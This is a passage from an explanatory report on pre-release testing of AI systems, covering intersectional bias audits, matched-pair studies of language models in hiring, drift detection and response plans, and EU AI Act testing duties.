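An audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race separately can miss gaps between subgroups defined by both. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 white women and 60 of 100 Black women. The selection rates are equal by sex and by race, but Black men and white women have an impact ratio of 0.67. New York City requires audits to compare such subgroups, while the EEOC saw no duty to do so, reasoning that a neutral procedure with no impact by race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup.

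However, splitting the applicants this way leaves few people in some groups. The New York City rule includes sample figures for 2,571 applicants, in which the impact ratio for women is 0.979. Among the overlapping groups, only Native American women fall below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. It selected 95 of 226 Black men, for a ratio of 0.806, which meets the four-fifths rule. Yet the evidence of a real gap is much stronger for Black men than for Native American women. When each group is compared with white men, who have the highest selection rate, the formula above gives a *z* of about 2.5 for Black men and only 0.9 for Native American women.

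Even the result for Black men could be due to chance. The sample has 14 overlapping groups, so an auditor compares 13 of them with the top group, and with that many comparisons, at least one is more likely to look significant by luck. If the auditor applies a common correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, the result for Black men is no longer significant.

Auditors can gather more data on small groups from a longer period, or from other employers that use the tool in the same way. New York City lets them leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they still publish the group's numbers. This avoids meaningless ratios, but it gives the smallest groups the least scrutiny.

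Some applicants do not state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If *a* people in that group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* people are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

Suppose the worked example also included 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40/120, or 33%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60/120, or 50%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0. These bounds are deliberately wide, as Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. But they show that a reported ratio of 0.8 can mean little when many applicants are missing from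 the count.

### Looking for causes and reporting

A gap in selection rates has several possible causes. The tool may respond to applicants' sex or race, or to something correlated with them, such as a career break. The groups may differ in relevant qualifications. A special recruiting programme can also bring in applicants who are not typical of their group, as the EEOC notes. For example, a drive to attract more women might lower women's selection rate without any change in the tool.

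Auditors can narrow down the cause of a gap between groups by comparing applicants for the same job with similar qualifications, and by removing or changing inputs to see whether the gap shrinks. They have to choose carefully which qualifications to adjust for. If an employer has always given women fewer chances to manage people, adjusting for management experience will hide part of their disadvantage. When two procedures predict performance about equally well, the EEOC expects an employer to use the one with less adverse impact, so auditors should also look for alternatives to the tool or the cut-off.

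The report should give the number of people in each group as well as the ratios, so that readers can test whether differences between groups could be due to chance. It should also state the tool's version, the source and dates of the data, the cut-off, and the number of people with missing information.

### Audits by matched pairs

Auditors can use matched pairs to test whether a tool responds to group membership itself. They write two applications that are identical except for a name or another marker of group, then compare the results. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious résumés to employers. Auditors of language models can repeat the test thousands of times at little cost. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes also using language models to write the résumés, changing one demographic trait at a time.

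*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of candidates with identical records, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

Only the pairs with different answers carry information about the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, the white candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. To test for chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, where *b* and *c* are the two counts:

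χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The result is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. These gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. If a model selected half of one group, a gap of 3 points would mean an impact ratio of 0.94.

An audit's result can depend on what the auditor asks the model for. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested also favoured women for interviews. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. Besides the names, the male versions had words such as "decisive" and the female versions had words such as "empathetic",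 and these words accounted for a good part of the gap.

The measured bias also depends on the choice of marker. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different markers of the same group can change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. It also describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage. Changing only the name produced no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons after correction, while switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. A single matched-pair result therefore applies only to the marker and question used, and a sensible audit would vary both.

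Averages over pairs can also hide instability. If changing the name helps the first candidate in 100 of 1,000 pairs and the second in another 100, the average gap is zero, although the name changed the outcome for a fifth of the pairs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found this instability in résumé summaries written by language models, and notes that standard fairness audits look for a consistent group advantage instead. Auditors can report the share of pairs with different answers, and repeat identical applications to measure how much the model's answers vary when the name stays the same. They can also test a version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored both male and female names below a nameless résumé and others scored both above it, a pattern that comparing only men with women would miss.

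Matched pairs suit a test before release because they need no personal data from real applicants and can include as many members of a small group as the auditor likes. But they are a narrower test than an audit of real outcomes. A ranking tool that never receives names will pass a test that changes only names, even if it rejects far more women than men because it penalises career breaks. Only an audit of outcomes on real or realistic applications would reveal that gap, and the auditor would need to do further work to tell whether the tool or the applicants' records had caused it.

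### The rest of the hiring process

The ranking tool is one of several steps, and small gaps can compound. Suppose women's selection rate is 90% of men's at the ranking stage, at a video interview and at a final interview. Each step meets the four-fifths rule, but women's chance of passing all three is 0.9³, or 73%, of men's. A later step can also offset an earlier one, so the whole process may have a good ratio even if the tool has a poor one.

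The EEOC first looks at the whole selection process for a job, and usually examines the separate steps only if the whole process has an adverse impact. This catches gaps that build up across steps, but a biased tool can pass if someone else corrects its effects. A provider seeking approval before release can't do this kind of audit, since it controls only its own step.

Neither approach counts people who never applied. Gerchick and colleagues note that some job seekers bypass automated hiring through informal channels, and others may never see the advertisement or decide not to answer it. If an advertisement put off all but the best-qualified women, those who applied would advance more often, and the tool's impact ratio would improve.

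## How a model can be tested for drift before release

To prepare for drift before release, a provider can test the model on data newer than its training data, simulate changes until the model fails, compare a new version with the old one on the same cases, and decide how it will detect and respond to drift after launch.

### Three kinds of drift

Let *X* stand for what a model receives, such as a CV, and *Y* for the right answer, such as whether the applicant is suited to the job. The probability of a particular input occurring with a particular answer is

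P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) P(*Y* | *X*)

Data drift is a change in P(*X*), which is how common each kind of input is, and concept drift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), which is the chance of each answer given that input.

Suppose half the applicants for a sales job have worked in shops. Of these, 60% are suited to the job, compared with 20% of the others, so 40% of all applicants are suited. If the share with shop experience falls to a quarter, only 30% of applicants are suited. This is data drift, and a ranking tool that learned the 60% and 20% figures is still accurate for both groups. Now suppose instead that the share stays at half, but the job moves online and only 30% of people with shop experience are suited to it. This is concept drift, and the tool's 60% estimate is now twice the true figure.

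Data drift can do harm too, because a model may be poor at judging kinds of input that were rare in its training data.

The model itself can also change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that companies offering language models online may change the model, its safety policies or the servers without changing the address that customers' software uses. It cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. An office agent built on such a model could suddenly start treating the same invoices differently.

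### Testing on later data

Developers can check for drift before release with a back-test, in which they train the model only on earlier records and test it on later ones. Developers often test on a random part of their data instead, but a random split mixes old and new records, so it hides changes over time.

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a study of fraud monitoring, Solozobov (2026) split 590,540 online transactions from a 182-day period by date. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and divided the following months into five 30-day windows. Fraud made up 2.5% of transactions in the training period and about 3.8% afterwards, a change that a random split would have hidden.

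The provider of the ranking tool could train it on applications from 2022 and test it on those from 2023, 2024 and 2025. If accuracy fell from 80% to 78% and then 71%, the provider would have a rough idea of how quickly the tool loses accuracy and when to retrain it. The provider should repeat the exercise with other starting years, since one bad year could be a fluke. It will probably train the version it sells on all the data, so the back-test results come from older versions built in the same way.

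A back-test covers only changes that have already happened, so one using data up to 2019 would not have tested a model against the changes caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. A back-test also requires the correct answers for the later records, which may not be available yet for the newest ones.

### Simulating changes

Developers can simulate changes that are missing from their records. The simplest way is to change the mix of cases, for example by testing the ranking tool on a sample with five times the usual share of applicants from the car industry. Developers can also add errors to the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that someone has to list the possible failures before these tests can be run.

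The simulation also has to be realistic. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared simulated changes with real ones. They trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one type of scanner, then tested them on real X-rays from another. They also tried to predict the change in performance, either with simple alterations such as extra contrast or blur, or with a generative model that redrew each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it.

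Across 18 trained models, the correlation between predicted and real changes in performance was 0.93 for the redrawn images and 0.30 for the best simple alteration. On one scanner, the simple alterations consistently underestimated the drop in performance. The generative method's correlation was only 0.69 on mammograms, where it also underestimated some of the losses. The method had to learn from images taken by the second scanner, although it didn't need diagnoses for them, so a hospital could use it to prepare only for a scanner already in use elsewhere.

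### Finding a breaking point

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated concept drift by weakening one relationship in the data until a model became unreliable. The data had 23 variables and came from a survey about mental health in technology workplaces. The model, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, predicted whether a respondent had sought treatment for a mental health condition.

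The researchers first built a causal model of the survey, a diagram showing how the variables influence each other, with an equation for each variable. An algorithm inferred the diagram from the data, within limits the researchers set, such as that no other variable influences age. They then used the equations to generate artificial respondents, and checked that these resembled the real ones and that the XGBoost model performed about equally well on both.

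In their scenario, people whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek professional help and try to treat themselves instead. If β is the strength of the link between interference and treatment, the simulated strength is

β′ = (1 + δ)β

A δ of −0.35 therefore makes the link 35% weaker. Lafrance and colleagues lowered δ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps and generated new respondents at each step. They measured the model's precision, which is the share of people it flagged as having sought treatment who really had. The breaking point is the smallest change that takes performance below a chosen floor:

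breaking point = min { |δ| : *M*(*C*, *D*(δ)) < τ }

*C* is the model under test, *D*(δ) is the data simulated with change δ, *M* is the performance measure and τ is the lowest acceptable value of *M*. About half the respondents had sought treatment, so guessing would give a precision of 0.5. The researchers set τ 40% higher, at 0.7.

Precision fell from 0.78 with no drift to 0.69 when the link was half as strong, and Lafrance and colleagues put the breaking point at a weakening of about 35%. The decline was uneven, and in one set of results precision was lower at a 15% weakening (0.68) than at 35% (0.72). With a different smoothing rule, the estimated breaking point was 28%, and 50 repeated simulations gave a 95% interval from 21% to 44%. The researchers recommend treating the breaking point as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

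Monitoring the inputs gave no useful warning. Tests on the work-interference variable found no change, as expected, because the simulation altered only the variable's link with treatment. A monitor of the overall pattern across all the inputs never raised an alarm. A second monitor checked each of the 22 inputs separately and raised alarms at 14 of the 21 drift levels, but the alarms began when the link was only 5% weaker and were unrelated to the size of the drift.

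The method was better at showing where the model was vulnerable. Lafrance and colleagues also weakened the relationships behind four other variables that the model relied on, by up to half, and none of these changes kept precision below the floor long enough to count as a failure. They also randomly shuffled the work-interference answers, a cruder test that ignores cause and effect. Precision fell to 0.55, so this test would have exaggerated the danger.

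These results depend on several assumptions. The survey must include every common cause of the variables it links, no variable can affect itself through a chain of others, and fairly simple linear equations must describe the relationships. A survey taken at one time can't establish which of two things came first. Lafrance and colleagues rebuilt the diagram in three other ways, once with a deliberately implausible link, and the breaking point stayed between 30% and 40%, which gives some reassurance about the diagram. But the main results come from one small survey dataset, and Lafrance and colleagues did not compare the breaking point with a real change in people's behaviour, whereas Stammel and colleagues made such a comparison with real scanners.

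A provider could test the ranking tool by weakening the link between shop experience and success in the job. If the tool fails when the link is 10% weaker, the provider should probably make it rely less on shop experience before selling it.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Drift from an update is easier to test for, because both versions exist before the new one goes live. The provider or deployer can run them on the same stored cases. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the share of cases whose outcome changes:

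*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for case *x*, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If two versions of an office agent choose differently between paying, declining and asking for approval on 60 of 1,000 stored invoices, *D* is 6%. The new version may still be better overall. If 35 of the changes correct a mistake and 25 introduce one, it makes ten fewer mistakes, but the company still has to examine the 25 new ones, which an average score would not show. *D* doesn't count changes within an outcome, such as paying the right invoice into the wrong account, so testers need to check those details separately.

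*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed set of test cases that covers the main tasks and past failures. The company would rerun it whenever the model, the prompts, the search method or the document collection changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that reliably identified which cases would get worse across different updates, so running only the cases that seem most at risk would save work but could miss failures.

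Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers set a separate standard for each kind of risk and hold back any update that fails one until someone has reviewed it. The standards for a coding assistant might be that more than 95% of its database code passes the tests, all its structured data is in the right format and none of its code breaks the security rules. Deployers can hold back an update only if the provider keeps the old version available, and they may not know about updates the provider makes without announcing them.

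One trial of drift testing ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login code was fairly stable between models, while tasks with structured data changed more. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced update. The change could also be due to chance, because the same prompt sometimes produced output that passed in one run and failed in another. A tester should therefore first run the old version several times to measure how much its answers vary without an update. The trial was small and largely manual, and the researchers chose their thresholds by intuition.

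### Choosing a drift detector

To detect data drift after launch, the provider compares new inputs with a baseline, usually the training data. It has to choose a detector and save the baseline before release.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index (PSI) as the most widely used measure in credit scoring. The provider divides a variable into groups and compares each group's share in the baseline, *q*ⱼ, with its share now, *p*ⱼ:

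PSI = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) ln(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

Suppose the ranking tool's applicants have become more experienced:

| Work experience | Baseline share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 5 to 10 years | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over 10 years | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The PSI is about 0.063. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the customary alarm level, so this shift would not trigger one. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a similar rule of thumb, in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

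These levels are the same for every sample size. Even if nothing had changed, a sample of 50 applicants would produce a PSI of 0.063 or more about a fifth of the time, while a sample of 1,000 would almost never do so. The provider can set a better alarm level by simulating many samples of the right size from the baseline shares, calculating the PSI of each, and finding the value that only 5% of them exceed. It also needs a rule for new categories, because the PSI is infinite when a group is empty in one period but not in the other.

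The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example, the share of applicants with under 5 years' experience fell from 0.5 to 0.4, and the share with 10 years or less fell from 0.8 to 0.7, so the largest gap is 0.1. The test needs values with a natural order, which job titles don't have. In large samples, it can flag trivial changes as significant. When the share of men in a sample of 100,000 went from 50% to 50.5%, du Pisanie and colleagues calculated a *p*-value of 0.15%, well below the usual 5% threshold, although the PSI for that change is only 0.0001.

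Both measures usually examine one variable at a time, so they can miss a change in how variables combine. Career breaks and senior posts might each be as common as before, but now appear on the same CVs. Kernel two-sample tests, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, can compare whole records. The tester chooses a formula for the similarity of any two records and calculates

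MMD² = (average similarity among old records) + (average among new records) − 2 × (average between old and new records)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the records between the two sets many times and counts how often the new result is at least as large as the original. The standard calculation compares every pair of records, so it becomes slow with large samples.

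A tester can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, take equal numbers of old and new records, label them 0 and 1, shuffle them and hold some back. They train a classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on the held-back records. If nothing has changed, the expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* held-back records. With 400 held-back records, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be strong evidence of drift.

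The classifier also helps to show what has changed, because the tester can look at which features and records it most easily identified as new. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, warns against including anything that simply tracks time. If applications have serial numbers, a classifier could use them to separate any two months perfectly, even if the applicants were the same.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many drift detectors on images with simulated changes. The best overall applied a set of Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the outputs of the kind of model being monitored. It detected 47% of the changes when given 100 new images and 79% when given 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21% and 67% with the same sample sizes. The exact rates may not apply to CVs, but an employer with 100 applicants a month should expect any of these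 detectors to miss many changes.

A detected change may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear difference between the official training and test images in a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes slanted differently. The difference did not make the model less accurate. To judge whether a change matters, they suggest finding the right answers for the records that the classifier rates most likely to be new, then checking the model's accuracy on them.

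These detectors compare inputs or the outputs computed from them, so they can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. To detect that kind of drift, the provider needs labels (correct answers) from after the launch.

### Waiting for the right answers

Label delay is the time it takes to learn the right answer after a model makes a prediction. According to Solozobov, it is days or weeks for card fraud, because customers have to notice and report the charges, and can be months or years in medicine. A bank that defines default as three missed payments within 12 months may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaulted.

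In one of Oda's experiments on artificial data, a monitor detected concept drift after 1,300 records when labels arrived immediately. It took 2,300 records when labels arrived 1,000 records late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late. The delay did not affect how quickly the monitor detected data drift, which it could do without labels.

Lafrance and colleagues also simulated late labels, assuming that their model assessed 300 people a day. An alarm was set to go off if precision fell by more than 0.05. With immediate labels, it first went off when the link was 15% weaker. With labels a week late, it first went off when the link was 25% weaker. It never went off with a delay of a month or a year, but the simulation covered only about five weeks, so an alarm a month late would have come after the end.

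The speed of the drift matters as well as the length of the delay. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time the drift takes. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive before the new relation between inputs and answers has fully replaced the old one. At 2, the old relation is completely gone by the time its labels arrive. If a job changes over six months and the employer needs a year to judge a new employee, the ratio is 2. The first full-year reviews would describe people chosen for the job as it was before the change, and retraining the tool on those reviews could make it worse.

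*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if labels are delayed for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions or the right answers, the accuracy estimate is only out of date. But the estimate is biased if some labels never arrive because the model rejected people. An employer can reduce this bias by advancing a few applicants at random, as in a bias audit.

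Before release, a provider can at least work out how many decisions the tool will make before anyone can check them. If an employer receives 200 applications a week and results take a year, the tool would screen about 10,400 people before the first full-year results came in.

### Deciding in advance how to respond

The final step before release is to write a plan that names the baseline, the detectors, the alarm levels and the person who must act on an alarm. The provider can set the alarm levels on past data from a stable period and then check them on separate data, although Oda found that some detectors gave false alarms at every setting. The levels should also allow for repeated checks. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of giving at least one in a year, if the weeks are independent.

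A simulated breaking point can help set the threshold for an alarm. If the ranking tool becomes unreliable when the link between shop experience and success is 35% weaker, the employer could regularly estimate the link from new employees' results and investigate once it is 20% weaker. Because the label delay still applies, a tool that becomes unreliable after only a small change is poorly suited to a job where results take a year to arrive.

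The plan also needs a rollback rule, which states when the company must return to the previous version. Rollback works well after a bad update but doesn't help much with concept drift, because the previous version probably learned the same outdated relation. Oda recommends retraining in that case, and reweighting or recalibrating the model when only the inputs have changed. In Oda's experiments, automatically retraining after a change in the inputs used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. If old and new inputs barely overlap, nobody can tell from the data whether the relation has changed, and Oda advises collecting new data or starting again with a new baseline. An employer that uses the ranking tool would need people ready to read the applications in the meantime.

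A company can limit the damage from problems these tests miss by first releasing the model to a small share of users, which engineers call a canary release. The office agent could handle one department's invoices for a month, with the old version ready to take over, before getting access to the rest of the company's money.

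## What laws now require before release

Of the rules described here, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring all three tests before release. Its duties for high-risk systems cover bias, resistance to attack and performance over time. None of them applies before December 2027, and providers choose most of the pass marks. US laws rely more on disclosure. China has set numerical pass marks for chatbots, and Canada sorts its government's automated systems into four levels and requires more checks at higher levels.

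### The EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems

The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them less than a week before. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, including the ranking tool. They will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

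The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its preamble, the main reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that will oversee and assess AI systems. The testing articles keep their numbers, but the law replaced Article 10(5), on using sensitive data to find bias, with a broader rule in a new Article 4a.

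Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider that began selling the ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without doing the Act's tests. Concept drift would not end the exemption, because the tool's design would stay the same even though the job had changed. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off major improvements.

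### Testing against the provider's own thresholds

Article 9 contains the main duty to test. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must show through testing before release that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. It may also test in real-world conditions, under separate rules.

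The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so the provider can't wait for the results before deciding what counts as passing. But the Act lets the provider choose the metrics and thresholds, and that choice can determine whether the system passes.

In the earlier example, the ranking tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. Two providers could both say they had set a threshold in advance, yet reach different results for this tool. One might require a measured ratio of at least 0.8, and the tool would pass whether the audit covered 100 people of each sex or 10,000. A more careful provider might require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 0.75. The tool would then fail the small audit, where the interval starts at 0.59, and pass the large one, where it starts at 0.78.

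The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on bias, though some vendors claim it does. Articles 9, 10 and 15 contain no such figure, and the four-fifths rule comes from US employment guidelines. A provider may adopt that rule's 0.8 ratio as its own threshold, but meeting it would not prove that the tool complies with EU law.

More precise criteria could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. The standards are late, so providers, including the ranking tool's, have to guess what a regulator will later find appropriate.

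### Examining data for bias

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine these data for biases that could harm people's health or safety, affect their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect the place and setting where the system will be used.

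Article 10's checks on training data differ from the bias audits described earlier, which count outcomes. A provider could find that women made up half of its training records and still sell a tool that penalises career breaks. Article 10 doesn't require providers to calculate impact ratios or compare error rates. But Article 9 requires them to assess risks to fundamental rights and to test for compliance, and the ranking tool's provider probably couldn't do that properly without measuring outcomes for different groups.

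The requirement to consider the setting should help with the haulage firm and the hospital, whose applicants differ. A provider selling to both would have trouble defending test data that came only from hospitals. However, neither article requires a separate audit for each employer.

EU data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to information about sex or age. Article 4a therefore matters more for an audit by ethnicity or disability than for one comparing men with women.

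The deleted Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The new article extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, such as an employer that uses the ranking tool, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by noting that bias can result from a deployer's actions as well as a provider's. The article does not require these additional groups to look for bias.

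The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
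- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Under the first condition, a provider should consider using matched pairs of invented applicants before it uses real people's ethnicity. The ban on access by other parties could cause more trouble because, read literally, it makes it difficult for an employer to give the data to an outside auditor, or to pool the data with other employers' when some groups are small.

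### Resistance to attack

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. Systems that keep learning after release need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later decisions as inputs. For instance, if the ranking tool learned from each year's hires, it could treat its own past rejections as evidence that similar people were unsuitable.

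The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must address corrupted training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information. A red team would test the ranking tool against broadly the same threats.

Article 9 requires testing for compliance with Article 15, so a provider has to produce some evidence that its system resists attack. An adversarial simulation is the obvious way to get it, though Article 15 does not mention red-teaming or an attack success rate. The provider decides how many attempts the testers make and how many successes are too many. Under the 2026 amendments, a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

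### Who checks the results

A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* page calls this "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products).

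Biometric systems such as remote facial recognition face a stricter rule. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body. AI in medical devices and other regulated products follows the product's assessment procedure, which often involves an outside assessor. The 2026 amendments clarify that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

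The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other listed uses. It would have to consider how well internal control was working and whether enough notified bodies were available.

The EU's rule therefore makes passing tests a legal condition for releasing the ranking tool, but the provider chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. A provider that tests badly or sets a very low threshold may release the tool and face questions only if an authority investigates later.

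National authorities will do most of this enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can enter business premises, demand access to an AI system and order corrections. It can also impose fines, and it can charge companies that do not cooperate daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

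Paying invoices and arranging conferences are not on the list of high-risk uses, so none of these tests would apply to an office agent that did only those things, however much money it controlled. The tests would apply if the provider also sold it for shortlisting applicants. The AI Office would generally supervise the provider if it had also developed the underlying model, and a national authority would usually do so if the provider had built the agent on someone else's model.

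### Changes and monitoring after release

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Systems that keep learning get an exception for changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. For example, the provider of a self-updating ranking tool could describe in advance how the tool would retrain each quarter and how much its performance could change.

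Article 72 covers drift in the outside world, which does not trigger a new assessment because nobody has modified the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must write it before release.

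Article 72 does not explicitly require the baseline, detectors or alarm levels described earlier, but a regulator could expect the plan to include them. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and does not itself require an employer to report how well its hires performed. Without that data, the ranking tool's provider is unlikely to detect concept drift.

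### A ban that depends on safeguards

One EU rule already ties release to the strength of a system's safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it.

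According to the law's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no significant technical modification. A provider would struggle to demonstrate this without adversarial simulation, so the ban in effect requires a red-team test for a narrow kind of harm. The ban applies to systems in every tier and, like Article 9, sets no maximum attack success rate.

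### Adversarial testing of frontier models in the EU

The Act's duties for frontier models already apply. They cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security breaches. Article 55 does not require the kind of bias audit used in hiring.

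It also does not state that the testing must come before release. That timing appears in an explanatory note, Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, which refers to evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release. The details are in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. Those that have not must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

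Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies are to carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must also do this before significant updates. They also run lighter tests throughout the model's life and monitor it after release.

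Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must describe and justify them in a framework that it shares with the AI Office. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before release, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Because the company sets its criteria in advance, the AI Office can check the company's decision against them. But two companies could both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

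Companies must have outside evaluators test some models. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomes this requirement, arguing that it brings in more expertise and makes the results more credible. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could become common if demand for evaluators grows faster than supply.

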